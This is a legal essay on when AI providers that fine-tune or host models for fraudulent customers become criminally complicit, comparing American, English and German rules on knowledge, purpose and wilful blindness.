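Seventeen per cent is not a high probability in the ordinary sense, since five out of six such customers are honest, but it may well be a substantial enough risk that carrying on without asking is reckless. Ninety-nine per cent clearly is high, and eighty per cent probably is too. But a defence lawyer would stress the Court's remark that a wilfully blind person "can almost be said to have actually known" the facts, which doesn't quite describe somebody who is wrong one time in five.

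The last row of the table shows what happens when the signs are not independent. Suppose the two signs are requests to delete the training data and to switch off logging. A hospital or law firm with a strict privacy policy would make both. If a third of the honest customers who show one sign also show the other, 99 honest customers will show both, and the probability falls from 80% to 27%. If the two signs always went together, the second would add no information and the probability would stay at 17%. Reviewers who count red flags without asking whether several have the same cause will be far too confident.

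These results also depend on the assumed share of customers who are malicious, which a provider rarely knows. If only 1 customer in 1,000 were malicious, the probability that a customer was malicious would be about 2% after one sign and about 29% after two independent signs.

Asking the customer a question can resolve more doubt than further calculation. Suppose 80% of honest customers can produce a genuine letter from their regulator, but only 8% of malicious ones can. If a customer has shown two independent warning signs and is 80% likely to be malicious, a letter would lower that probability to about 29%, and failure to produce one would raise it to about 95%. A provider that has reached 80% and instructs its staff not to ask runs a serious risk of being found willfully blind under *Global-Tech*.

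The legal test is what the defendant actually believed. An engineer who sees one warning sign and decides, on too little evidence, that the customer is almost certainly a criminal meets the first condition if the customer turns out to be one. The condition is not met if the engineer sees three signs and sincerely thinks nothing of them, although a jury may not believe that.

### Knowledge spread across a company

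Three independent signs of fraud can easily reach three different employees. A data engineer reads the odd letters, someone in accounts notices that an unrelated company pays the bills, and a support agent handles a complaint that the recipients' banks keep intervening. If each sign is as strong as those in the example, each employee has reason to put the chance of fraud at about 17%, while someone with all three facts would put it at 99%. American courts have disagreed about whether the company "knows" of the fraud in such a case.

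The leading case on adding together what different employees know is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with a lump sum above the limit. The bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction as proper and even necessary, because large companies divide knowledge among their staff.

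*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article on the University of Chicago Law Review's website, explains the reason for such a doctrine. If a company knew only what some individual employee knew, managers could split a criminal project among separate teams so that nobody knew the whole plan.

The critics have gained ground since. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in a civil case about false claims for government money, refused to let a plaintiff prove guilty knowledge by combining pieces of "innocent" knowledge held by officials who might never have met. A Pennsylvania court had already accepted that employees' knowledge can be combined, but said that specific intent cannot. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that even the Bank of New England decision didn't really depend on the doctrine, since a head teller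 had known that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and had once skipped the report because he was "a good customer". They also say that in late 2025 senior Justice Department officials told prosecutors to charge companies mainly where they could also charge an individual. The three are lawyers at a firm that advises companies, but their reading of the case is fair.

The doctrine is therefore weak support for a charge of complicity against an AI provider, particularly where the accomplice must want the crime to succeed. A prosecutor would do much better to find one engineer, manager or salesperson who had put the facts together. Nyquist and colleagues warn, however, that courts are reluctant to protect a company that has split up information on purpose. Teams may be separated by accident, but a manager who forbids support staff to talk to the engineers about one suspicious customer is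 deliberately avoiding the truth.

### When the provider learned

To be complicit, a provider must know about the crime at the time it helps. Suppose a provider delivers a tailored model's weights in good faith in March, and reads in June that the customer has been arrested for fraud. The provider can't take the weights back, but what it learned in June does not make its work in March criminal.

If the provider hosts the model, it is still helping in June. Any repair it makes after that is new help, given knowingly. Leaving the model running is a closer question, because Cox went on serving subscribers it knew were infringing and won. But those subscribers had the same internet connection as everybody else. A model trained on one fraudster's scripts serves only him, so a provider that keeps it running can't say it is treating him like any other customer.

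Pentalpha's sales show how the proof of knowledge can change from one date to the next. Pentalpha learned in April 1998 that the French company was suing Sunbeam over the fryers, and it went on to sell them to two more retailers. Its knowledge was hard to dispute from then on, so the Supreme Court needed to rely on wilful blindness only for the earlier sales.

Warnings don't always prove what a provider knew. In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs by carrying parcels for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that drug regulators and Congress had warned it repeatedly and that it kept shipping even after pharmacy owners had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. According to Just Security, the judge had asked to hear from two federal drug agents who spoke with FedEx regularly but had never told it to stop serving any pharmacy.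 A warning that names the customer and describes the conduct is better evidence than a general one, and a provider that receives a vague warning would be wise to ask what it means.

A company's later conduct can also be evidence of what it knew earlier. The Bank of New England learned in August 1984 that McDonough was under investigation, but it filed no reports on him until a grand jury subpoena arrived the next year. The court let the jury consider this delay as evidence of the bank's state of mind during the earlier withdrawals. A provider that learns of a fraud in June and does nothing until the police call in December will find it harder to persuade a jury that it was innocent in March.

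### Does monitoring create guilt?

If knowing about a customer's crimes can make a provider complicit, the provider may be tempted to monitor its customers as little as possible. Reading its logs creates evidence of what it knew, which a competitor that keeps no logs avoids. Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about civil suits in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He expects the threat of liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and finds this disturbing because society relies on them to discover those risks.

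On the numbers above, wilful blindness, the usual reply to this loophole, closes only part of it. A provider that never looks at any customer has no reason to think a given one more than 1% likely to be malicious, so it doesn't meet the first condition, belief in a high probability. A provider that sees one sign and then switches off its logging has acted deliberately, but at 17% it still doesn't meet that condition. The doctrine covers a provider that stops looking once the probability reaches 80%, but by then it has already seen a good deal. Kennedy's point about reasons also matters here, because a company that keeps no logs for any hospital, in order to protect patients, has not set out to avoid learning about one dishonest hospital.

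A provider will find it much harder to stay ignorant when its own engineers do the tailoring. It is more tempted not to look when customers fine-tune the model themselves or when it hosts the model after delivery, because nobody at the provider has to read anything. A provider that doesn't look in those cases risks a negligence suit, since failing to look can itself be negligent.

Monitoring is also less dangerous for the provider than feared. A provider that discovers a fraud and stops helping has not knowingly assisted it. The main difficulty is deciding what to do about hundreds of weak warnings. If the provider drops every customer who shows one sign, it loses 297 honest customers to remove 60 criminals. If it keeps them, it will have a record that somebody once suspected each of those 60. The best protection is to record why the reviewer suspected the customer, what the customer said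 when asked, and why the reviewer believed the answer, because a reviewer who sincerely believes the customer is honest neither knows of the crime nor is wilfully blind to it.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts should check beforehand that developers are investigating the risks. If every provider had to monitor the models it tailors, none could gain an advantage by looking less closely than its competitors.

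## Purpose or knowledge: the dispute in American criminal law

Suppose a manager at an AI provider learns that a customer is defrauding pensioners. He doesn't care whether the fraud succeeds, and he has the engineers finish fine-tuning the customer's model at the usual price. American judges have disagreed since at least the 1930s about whether knowingly helping is enough to make him an accomplice, or whether he must also want the crime to succeed. The disagreement matters to AI companies because a company that helps a fraudster usually wants the fee and doesn't care about the fraud.

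### Forged banknotes and stolen silver

The best-known statement of the purpose rule comes from the opinion in *United States v. Peoni*, a counterfeiting case. Peoni sold forged banknotes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, and the police arrested Dorsey when he tried to use them in Brooklyn. All three knew the notes were fake, according to Quimbee's case summary for law students. Peoni was plainly guilty of possessing the notes himself, but prosecutors also charged him as an accessory to Dorsey's possession of them.

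Judge Learned Hand (1938), in *United States v. Peoni*, held that Peoni was not an accessory to Dorsey's crime. He reviewed the old legal definitions of an accessory and found that none depended on how likely the help was to lead to the crime. An accomplice had to want the crime to happen and "seek by his action to make it succeed". Peoni already had his money, and it made no difference to him whether Regno spent the notes or sold them on.

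In *Reading Rosemond*, a law review article on a later case, Garvey is puzzled that courts treat the three-page *Peoni* opinion as the classic authority. Peoni had dealt with Regno, not with Dorsey, so his link to the crime was unusually remote. An AI provider would be in his position if it tailored a model for one gang and that gang sold a copy to another.

People often sum up Hand's rule as requiring an accomplice to have a stake in the crime. That phrase comes from another case, *United States v. Falcone* (1940), Hand's opinion about merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers. A share of the proceeds is good evidence that a helper wants the crime to succeed, but a helper can want it for other reasons, as when an engineer with a grudge against the victims works for nothing.

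Judge Parker (1940), in *Backun v. United States*, took a harder line on sellers. Zucker had gone to a pawnshop in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a large quantity of silverware, some of it stolen. He testified that he had bought it all in New York from Backun, who kept it in a closet and in his cellar. Second-hand silver had no market in New York but a good one in the South, and Backun knew that Zucker would take the silverware there. Prosecutors charged Backun with transporting stolen goods across state lines, although Zucker had carried them.

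Parker rejected the idea that an accomplice must have a stake in the crime. He reasoned that a man who gives a felon the means to commit a felony, knowing what they are for, is surely guilty, and he saw no reason why accepting payment should make the man innocent. Someone who sells a gun to a man he knows is planning a murder would hardly escape conviction by showing that he charged full price. Parker wrote that the seller's will "assents" to the crime because he could refuse to sell. Under this reasoning, the manager who has the engineers finish the fraudster's model is guilty.

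*Backun* is weaker authority than this reasoning suggests. Backun was selling goods he knew were stolen, so he was not an ordinary merchant. Zucker testified that Backun wanted to sell to him because he made trips south, and Parker held that this evidence was enough to show guilt even if knowledge alone was not. Backun might therefore have lost under Hand's rule too. One of the three judges agreed only with the result, which was a new trial because prosecutors had not proved that the stolen pieces were worth the $5,000 the statute required.

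Parker also relied on a Connecticut case about a man who installed a ticker, a machine that prints market prices, for use in illegal gambling. The court said that a tradesman who knowingly equips a burglar for a particular burglary can't excuse himself by pointing out that thousands of honest people buy the same tools. AI providers will be tempted to make the same excuse. But in the passage Parker quoted, the tradesman also intends the burglar to use the tools for the crime, which is closer to Hand's view than to Parker's.

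### The drafters who changed their minds

The *Model Penal Code*, drafted under Herbert Wechsler of Columbia University, first followed Parker's view and later Hand's. Its 1953 draft covered anyone who wanted the crime to happen and helped with it. It also covered anyone who knew that another person was committing or planning a crime and knowingly gave substantial help. The American Law Institute dropped the second part, and section 2.06 of the finished Code requires "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence.

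The drafters' commentary lists people whom the rejected rule could have caught. A landlord rents out a house knowing that the tenant will run a brothel in it. A telephone company serves a customer it knows is a bookmaker. An employee processes a shipment he knows is illegal as part of his ordinary work. A farm boy clears the ground for an illicit still. Few people would want to punish the farm boy as severely as the distiller. The employee is much like an engineer who gets a ticket about a customer she knows is a fraudster and fixes the fault because it is her turn.

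The Code does not require an accomplice to act with purpose toward every part of a crime. Garvey explains that lawyers usually read section 2.06 as requiring the accomplice to want the principal's conduct and, for the results of that conduct, to have only the state of mind that the crime itself requires. Suppose an engineer tailors a model to sell counterfeit medicines in return for a share of the profits, and a patient dies from taking them. She wanted the sales, so a jury could convict her of manslaughter if she consciously disregarded the risk that somebody would die, even though she did not want the death. The Code leaves courts to decide what state of mind an accomplice must have about surrounding circumstances, such as a victim's age.

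Under draft rules in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 22*, prosecutors could convict an accomplice even if the principal had never been prosecuted or had been acquitted by a jury, as long as they proved that the crime took place. This matters in AI cases because the fraudster may be in a country that will not extradite him, while the engineers are easy to find.

### What *Rosemond* settled and what it left open

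The Supreme Court's fullest discussion of the question came in a case about a drug deal in a Utah park. Justus Rosemond and two others went there to sell a pound of marijuana, but the buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs. Someone in Rosemond's group then fired several shots, and witnesses disagreed about who. Federal law adds at least five years to a drug trafficker's sentence for using or carrying a gun and at least ten if the gun goes off. Prosecutors argued that Rosemond was guilty even if his companion had fired, because he had aided an armed drug deal.

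Justice Kagan (2014), in *Rosemond v. United States*, called Hand's formula "canonical". She held that someone who actively participates in a crime, knowing its full extent, intends that crime. Rosemond had argued that he could be an accomplice to the gun offense only if he had wanted a gun at the deal. Kagan disagreed, writing that it makes no difference whether a participant joins in "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". She gave the example of a getaway driver who argues for robbing a convenience store but is outvoted by companions who prefer a bank. If he drives them to the bank, he is an accomplice to bank robbery.

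The Court did rule for Rosemond on the timing of his knowledge. He had to know about the gun early enough to do something about it, such as walk away, and the trial judge hadn't told the jury so. If a companion's gun first appears in the middle of the deal, finishing quietly may be the safest choice, and a jury may conclude that the defendant never meant to help with an armed deal. An AI provider could be in a similar position if it discovered a customer's fraud and detectives asked it to keep the model running for another week while they traced the money.

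An accomplice must also know about the whole crime that prosecutors charge. Federal law adds two years to a fraudster's sentence for aggravated identity theft, for instance when he poses as a real bank manager to deceive his victims. An engineer might know that a customer sends fraudulent emails but not that he signs them with a real person's name. By Kagan's reasoning, she could be an accomplice to the fraud but not to the identity theft.

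*Rosemond* does not settle when someone who merely sells to a criminal becomes an accomplice. In a footnote, the Supreme Court distinguished active participants from people who "incidentally facilitate" a crime. Its example was a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and the justices said they had no view on what would make him an accomplice. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, concluded that the decision left unclear whether a helper must have purpose or only knowledge.

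Garvey offers several ways of reconciling Kagan's holding with Hand's rule, and two of them have very different consequences for an AI provider. On one reading, Rosemond wanted the drug deal and chose to join it, so he could not complain when it turned out to be a more serious crime than he would have liked. This reading would not help prosecutors against an engineer who never wanted any crime. On the other reading, the more someone does, the less prosecutors have to prove about what they wanted, so knowledge is enough for an active participant and purpose is required only for an incidental facilitator.

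Under this second reading, the provider's position depends on which group its engineers belong to. A company that sells a fraudster a standard subscription looks like the gun shop. Engineers who spend three months on his scripts, testing which wording gets pensioners to reply and retraining the model when it fails, look more like Rosemond. A defence lawyer would answer that Kagan described an accomplice as someone who joins the venture and shares in its benefits, and that engineers on a normal salary do neither. But Kagan also relied on an earlier case in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who helped run a secret distillery knowing that it existed to evade liquor taxes, so the defence weakens as the engineers' work comes closer to running the fraud.

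Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in part in *Rosemond v. United States*, pointed out that some earlier Supreme Court cases required purpose and others only knowledge. He thought this tension mattered little, because the two differ only slightly when judges understand purpose properly. People often intend to do things they don't enjoy. Someone may go to work only to keep the family from destitution and still intend to put in a full day's work.

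Under Alito's distinction between intent and motive, working for a salary doesn't by itself protect an engineer, because the salary is only her motive. If her task is to make pensioners reply with their card details, and she keeps adjusting the model until they do, it is hard to say that she didn't intend them to reply, even if she would gladly have worked on something else. Lawyers can argue about whether that intent is enough if she is indifferent to whether the fraudster then empties the accounts. Courts have often inferred purpose from a service made to suit a criminal, and a provider that tailors a model is much more exposed to that inference than one that sells standard access.

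### Whether knowledge should be enough

The main argument for requiring purpose is that businesses should be free to sell lawful things without investigating their customers. Taken literally, this is a weak objection to Parker's rule, because the rule doesn't hold a seller liable for a crime the seller knew nothing about. The stronger version is that prosecutors may overestimate what a company knew, and a company that expects this will turn away honest customers who look odd.

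Suppose a provider would make $30,000 on a fine-tuning contract and estimates a 17% chance that the customer is malicious, the figure for one warning sign in the earlier example. Suppose also that one malicious customer in a hundred leads to a prosecution that costs the provider $20 million. The expected cost is 17% of 1% of $20 million, or $34,000, so the provider refuses the work, even though about five in six such customers are honest.

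The assumed $20 million is plausible. According to Just Security, UPS paid $40 million to settle allegations about parcels from illegal online pharmacies, similar to those FedEx fought in court. Before the FedEx trial, the judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove the company both knew of the illegal drugs and intended their distribution. A purpose rule gives an innocent company a better chance of winning such a case, though FedEx still had to go to trial to benefit from it.

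In *Technology and the Guilty Mind* (2015), Benton Martin and Jeremiah Newhall examine how these rules apply to technology companies. Earlier scholars had written a great deal about providers' civil liability but had largely ignored criminal law. Martin and Newhall observe that the same willingness to push limits that produces successful technology also leads some companies to break the law. They want courts to deter the lawbreakers without discouraging the inventors. This is difficult with a general product, because any rule strict enough to stop its criminal users may also stop the product itself. It is easier with tailoring, because a provider can turn down one customer's project and keep selling the same model to everyone else.

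The case for convicting on knowledge alone is strongest when the crime is very serious. Hardly anyone thinks that a chemist who sells a poisoner the right dose, knowing what it is for, should go free because he was indifferent to the death. Garvey mentions a common proposal under which knowledge would be enough for very serious crimes, such as murder, and prosecutors would have to prove purpose for the rest. A provider that knowingly tailored a model to help a customer make a nerve agent would then be an accomplice whatever its purpose. The proposal is harder to apply to fraud. Taking $500 from one pensioner is a relatively minor crime, but a customer can use a tailored model to write to thousands of pensioners, and a legislature would have to decide whether many small thefts together count as a serious crime.

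Parker's point about refusal is also stronger for a company than for its staff. A company that knows its customer is a fraudster can decline the contract and lose one fee. A junior engineer who refuses the work may lose her job, and perhaps a work visa that depends on it. That is a reason for leniency towards her, but Alito's distinction applies here too, because her fear explains why she helped and doesn't show that she lacked the intent to help.

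The most serious objection to Parker's rule concerns punishment. An accomplice to federal wire fraud faces the same 20-year maximum as the fraudster, even if he was merely indifferent. Judges can and do give minor participants shorter sentences, but they cannot go below a minimum set by statute. Rosemond received ten years for the gun on top of his other sentence, although the jury may have convicted him only as an accomplice. As long as the law has nothing between full guilt and acquittal, courts have a good reason not to treat indifferent sellers as accomplices.

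Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, a defence lawyer's column about the Florida State University shooting, argues that the purpose rule leaves a gap. California requires an accomplice to murder to share the killer's purpose. Sheppard expects AI developers there to have a good defence however foreseeable the deaths were, because their products have lawful uses and they have no stake in the crimes. Sheppard suggests treating a chatbot's responses, when given with full information about a planned crime, as functionally equivalent to a guilty mind, but acknowledges that it is unclear whom the courts would then punish. Tailoring cases rarely need this approach, because a human has usually read the customer's material.

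### What the theorists add

Scholars disagree about what Hand's rule means and whether it is right. Garvey quotes the philosopher and lawyer Gideon Yaffe, who wrote that courts have done an admirable job of "pretending as though they know exactly what Hand meant". Yaffe also argues that the state of mind required of the principal is irrelevant to the one required of the accomplice, contrary to how many lawyers read the Model Penal Code.

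Sanford Kadish's *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) explains why the law needs a separate doctrine for accomplices. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill causes the damage at the bottom. But a fraudster decides for himself to commit fraud, so the law doesn't treat the engineer who helped him as having caused it, and it needs another basis for holding her responsible. In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), Kadish asks why a person who recklessly kills is guilty of a crime while one who recklessly helps a killer usually isn't. The question is awkward for defenders of the purpose rule, who would acquit even a helper who was certain she was aiding a crime.

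In *Condoning the Crime* (2015), Alexander Sarch looks for a position between the two rules by asking mainly whether the helper condones the crime. A person can condone something he doesn't want. The manager who hears about the fraud and says it's the customer's business seems to condone it, whereas an engineer who protests without success and finishes her last shift before resigning arguably doesn't. Condoning is hard to prove, because a careful manager can condone a fraud without saying or writing anything.

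*Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices* (Hurd and Moore, 2016) proposes amending both the traditional rules and the Model Penal Code so that guilt follows moral blame more closely. But moral philosophers tend to blame many people whom Hand's rule would acquit. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which no single airman's contribution mattered much. An airman could dread the result and still intend to do his share. Because Kutz requires that intention, he would probably blame an engineer who works on the fraud as a member of the team more readily than a shop that sells the team its laptops.

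In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a helper can deserve plenty of blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it adds to the blame. They assess blame by how bad the main wrong is, how much the helper contributed, and how responsible the helper was for contributing, which depends partly on what the helper knew. They discuss the aid agencies that fed refugees after the Rwandan genocide in camps that the killers controlled. The agencies did not share the killers' aims, but they knew that their food and medicine were sustaining the killers. Lepora and Goodin accept that a complicit act can be the right thing to do overall, as feeding starving refugees may be. A provider that tailors a model for a fraudster has no such justification.

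These accounts make it hard to argue that the indifferent manager has done nothing wrong, but they don't show that he deserves the same sentence as the fraudster. Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which suggests that he deserves a lighter sentence.

### A separate, lesser offence

New York has a lesser crime, criminal facilitation, for people like him. A person commits it by giving somebody the means or opportunity for a crime while "believing it probable" that the recipient intends to commit one, if the help does aid a felony. The basic offence is a misdemeanour that carries less than a year in jail. If the helper believes that the other person probably intends one of the gravest felonies, such as murder, and the help aids it, the offence becomes a felony with a maximum of 15 years, but the helper is still not treated as a murderer.

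Arizona, Kentucky and Tennessee have similar offences that require knowledge. In 1971 a national commission on reforming criminal law proposed a federal one, covering anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to a felon, but Congress never adopted it. Courts deciding whether help was substantial would have considered whether the felon could easily and lawfully have got the same thing elsewhere. That would have protected a company selling standard chatbot accounts much more than one whose engineers had built something for the felon alone.

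New York's offence could cover a provider that fine-tunes a model on a fraudster's scripts, connects it to a list of victims, switches off a filter or repairs the system after banks have blocked it. The provider must believe that this customer probably intends a crime, so general awareness that some customers are fraudsters isn't enough. The tailored model must also have helped with the felony, so the provider hasn't committed the offence if the fraudster drops the model after a week and goes back to writing the letters by hand.

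The offence puts honest providers at risk, because "probable" is a lower standard than knowledge. A manager who thinks there is a 60% chance that a customer is committing fraud, and goes ahead, could be guilty if the customer is. A short sentence seems defensible for being careless with other people's savings, but a long one wouldn't be. A legislature that copied New York's low threshold should therefore copy its low penalty too.

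### One contract under each rule

Suppose a company that calls itself a retirement club pays a provider $200,000 to fine-tune a model that writes to pensioners about an investment. Six weeks into the work, the club's sales director tells the provider's project manager that the investment doesn't exist and that the club pays early members with later members' money. The manager believes him, says that what the club does is its own business, and has the engineers finish. The provider charges its normal price and takes no share of the proceeds. The club then uses the model to steal $2 million.

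A jury that follows Hand and believes the manager was indifferent should acquit him. Under Parker's reasoning, or the Model Penal Code's first draft, it should convict him of the fraud. Under *Rosemond*, the answer depends on whether the judge regards the manager as an active participant. The prosecutors' best evidence that he was would be his team's work on the club's letters after the sales director confessed. In New York he would be guilty of criminal facilitation and face less than a year in jail, whereas an accomplice to the theft itself could face up to 25 years because the club stole more than $1 million.

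The verdicts change again if the manager's state of mind is different, as long as the work and the theft stay the same.

| The manager's state of mind | Purpose rule | Knowledge rule | New York's facilitation offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks fraud possible but unlikely | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Thinks fraud probable, at about 60% | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| Knows of the fraud and doesn't care | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
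| Knows of the fraud and wants it to succeed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

A manager in the second row could still be guilty under the knowledge rule if a jury thought that 60% was a high probability and that he had deliberately avoided finding out more. In the last row, New York prosecutors would charge him with the theft and have little need for the lesser offence.

The engineers whom the manager told nothing are not guilty under any of the rules. The provider itself may be at greater risk in New York from a misdemeanour charge than from a felony charge. For most felonies, prosecutors must prove that the company's board or a senior manager took part in the crime or at least recklessly tolerated it. For a misdemeanour such as basic facilitation, they can convict the company for what any employee did on its behalf within the scope of the job, so one project manager's word to one customer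 could be enough.

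## How England and Germany judge knowing assistance

Under Hand's purpose rule, a jury should acquit the manager who learned that the retirement club was a fraud and had his engineers finish its model anyway. In England, he would be an accomplice. He would also be one in Germany if fraud was the club's only business, but German judges disagree about cases where the customer also does honest business.

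### England: intending to help

Since 1861 English courts have been able to try and punish anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a serious offence as if they had committed it. The leading case on helpers who don't care whether the crime happens is *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959). The Coal Board's weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his lorry was over the weight limit, but gave him his ticket and let him drive off. The Board was convicted of aiding and abetting the driver's offence and lost its appeal. Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he is "indifferent whether the third man lives or dies" and wants only the profit. The US Supreme Court declined to decide almost exactly this gun-seller example in *Rosemond*, 55 years later.

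The UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016) is the main modern authority. Jogee had shouted encouragement outside a house in Leicester while his friend Hirsi, inside the front door, stabbed a man to death. The jury convicted Jogee of murder under a rule from the 1980s that made someone who joined in one crime guilty of a further crime if he had foreseen that his companion might commit it. The Court held that the rule was a mistake, and that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it criminal. Foreseeing the crime is evidence of that intention, sometimes strong evidence, but doesn't replace it.

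This sounds like the American purpose rule but is wider, because a person can intend to help without wanting the crime to happen. The Court gave the example of an arms supplier who doesn't know what his customer will do. Relying on *Gamble*, it said that anyone who is aware that an offence is going to be committed and deliberately assists it is guilty. The retirement club's manager was aware of the coming offence and deliberately assisted it.

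A helper need not know every detail of the crime. In an earlier case that the Court approved, a man was convicted after guiding a car to a country inn for a terrorist group. He knew that his companions meant to attack the inn, but not whether they would shoot or bomb it. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a customer will cheat pensioners needn't know whether it will use fake investments or fake calls from the bank. But the helper must know the facts that make the conduct criminal. Two solicitors who handled a house sale were not convicted because nobody had told them that the buyer had secretly paid £250 more than the legal maximum. Engineers whose manager hides a customer's fraud from them are in the same position.

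### England: crimes that never happen

Nobody can be an accomplice to a crime that never takes place. If police arrest the club's directors before the model writes its first letter, prosecutors can still use the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. Section 45 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will help, even if nobody commits the crime. Section 44 covers people who intend to help, and section 46 covers those who believe that one of several crimes will follow but don't know which. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the crime itself.

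Section 45 also applies to help with a crime already under way. In the High Court case *Omar Scott v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), a man exchanged calls and texts with a prisoner who illegally kept a phone in his cell. The prisoner already had the phone when the calls began, but the judges held that the section covers encouraging someone to continue an offence. An engineer who retrains a fraudster's model partway through the fraud is helping a crime continue in much the same way.

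Under section 47, prosecutors must prove that the defendant believed the principal would do the act, but they need only prove recklessness about whether the principal would do it with a guilty mind, or in the circumstances that make it criminal. Suppose the manager is certain that the club will send its letters and thinks there is a 60% chance that the investment is fake. On the wording of the Act, he could be guilty if going ahead was reckless, although under *Jogee* his suspicion would only be evidence against him. The House of Commons Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) called these provisions "tortuous", echoing the Court of Appeal.

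Parliament balanced this breadth with a defence of acting reasonably. The defendant must prove that his conduct was reasonable in the circumstances he knew of, or in circumstances he reasonably believed to exist. The court considers, among other things, how serious the expected crime was, what purpose he claims to have had and what authority he claims to have acted under. A provider that keeps a fraudster's model running for a week because detectives asked it to would have a good defence. So might one that had doubts, asked for the customer's licence and checked it with the regulator. The defence applies only to the offences in this part of the Act, so a provider charged as an ordinary accomplice to a completed fraud can't use it, though its reasons would still be relevant to its intent.

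A provider's location gives it little protection. A person anywhere in the world can commit these offences if they know or believe that the crime might take place even partly in England or Wales. An engineer in California who knowingly tailors a model to write fraudulent messages to pensioners in Leeds could therefore break English law, though bringing her to trial could be difficult.

### Germany: accepting that a crime may happen

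Section 27 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime. Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), interprets "help" broadly. The BGH (2025) restated that any act that furthers the crime counts, even if the crime would have happened without it or the act helped only with the preparations.

In German law, the helper must intend both to help and that the principal's crime be carried out, but "intend" has a broader meaning than in English law. It is enough to see a crime as possible and accept it, which is called conditional intent. Someone who sees the danger but trusts that no harm will come of it is only negligent. The line can be hard to draw, as in an illegal street race on Berlin's Kurfürstendamm that killed an uninvolved motorist. According to the law journal HRRS (2023), the Constitutional Court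 let a driver's conviction for an intentional killing stand because the trial judges had considered all the circumstances, above all how dangerous the race was, and found that he had recognised the risk and accepted it.

Without limits, this rule would make many shopkeepers accomplices. Even a shopkeeper who merely suspected that the customer buying the ladder was a burglar might have accepted the possibility of a burglary. The BGH therefore has special rules for "neutral" acts, meaning ordinary things people do in the course of their work.

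The BGH (2026) restated these rules in March. If everything the principal is doing is aimed at a crime and the helper knows it, the helper's work stops being an everyday act, and the court treats it as siding with the criminal. The helper must be certain of the crime but needn't want it, according to *Übung im Strafrecht für AnfängerInnen II*, a University of Freiburg exercise for law students (Hefendehl, Schaum and Uhl, 2019). A helper who merely thinks a crime is possible is normally not an accomplice. The exception is a risk so high that, by helping, he has made it his business to support someone plainly inclined to commit a crime. The court has not set a percentage for this risk. A provider that has seen one ordinary warning sign, which means a 17% chance of fraud on the earlier figures, is probably safe from liability, but one that has seen three probably isn't.

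### Customers who also do honest work

The rules do not settle how to treat a helper who knows that a customer both commits crimes and runs a genuine business. Two of the BGH's panels have resolved this question differently.

In July 2025, the Fourth Criminal Panel decided the case of a building contractor who hired a subcontractor he knew was cheating the social insurance system. The contractor also rented lodgings to the man's workers and found him a tax adviser. The panel held that none of this was assistance, because a builder needs orders, lodgings and tax advice whether or not he cheats. But the contractor had also helped the subcontractor switch from one shell company to the next, which hid the cheating, and had kept disguised records of hours worked. The panel upheld the guilty verdicts on three of four counts because those acts are not a normal part of building.

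The First Criminal Panel disagreed in the March 2026 decision. The defendant had found lodgings and vehicles for illegally employed demolition workers and had used his past in biker gangs to intimidate people for the employers. The panel held that he was an accomplice even though the lodgings and vehicles would have been useful to an honest firm. It rejected the Fourth Panel's test because the same help can have several uses, and because looking at one act in isolation obscures its purpose. It noted that the BGH had treated the sale of a cigarette-making machine as assistance, though a buyer could use such a machine lawfully. The panel said that its case differed on the facts, so the disagreement didn't affect the outcome and remains unresolved.

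Under the Fourth Panel's test, a provider that builds the booking model for the fraudster's car wash is not complicit. Under the First Panel's approach, it would probably matter whether the car wash had some part in the frauds, such as laundering the money. But if engineers tune a model to write letters selling an investment that they know doesn't exist, both panels would very likely treat them as accomplices, because an honest business has no use for such letters.

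### Why the Cyberbunker hosts were not accomplices

A helper can know a good deal about his customers' crimes and still not know enough to be guilty of assisting them. From 2013 to 2019 a group ran a data centre in a former NATO bunker in western Germany, renting out servers anonymously and promising to keep customers online "no matter what!". About 84% of the customers used the servers for crime, and one marketplace hosted there handled nearly 240,000 drug deals. Prosecutors wanted the eight defendants convicted both of assisting the crimes and of belonging to a criminal organisation.

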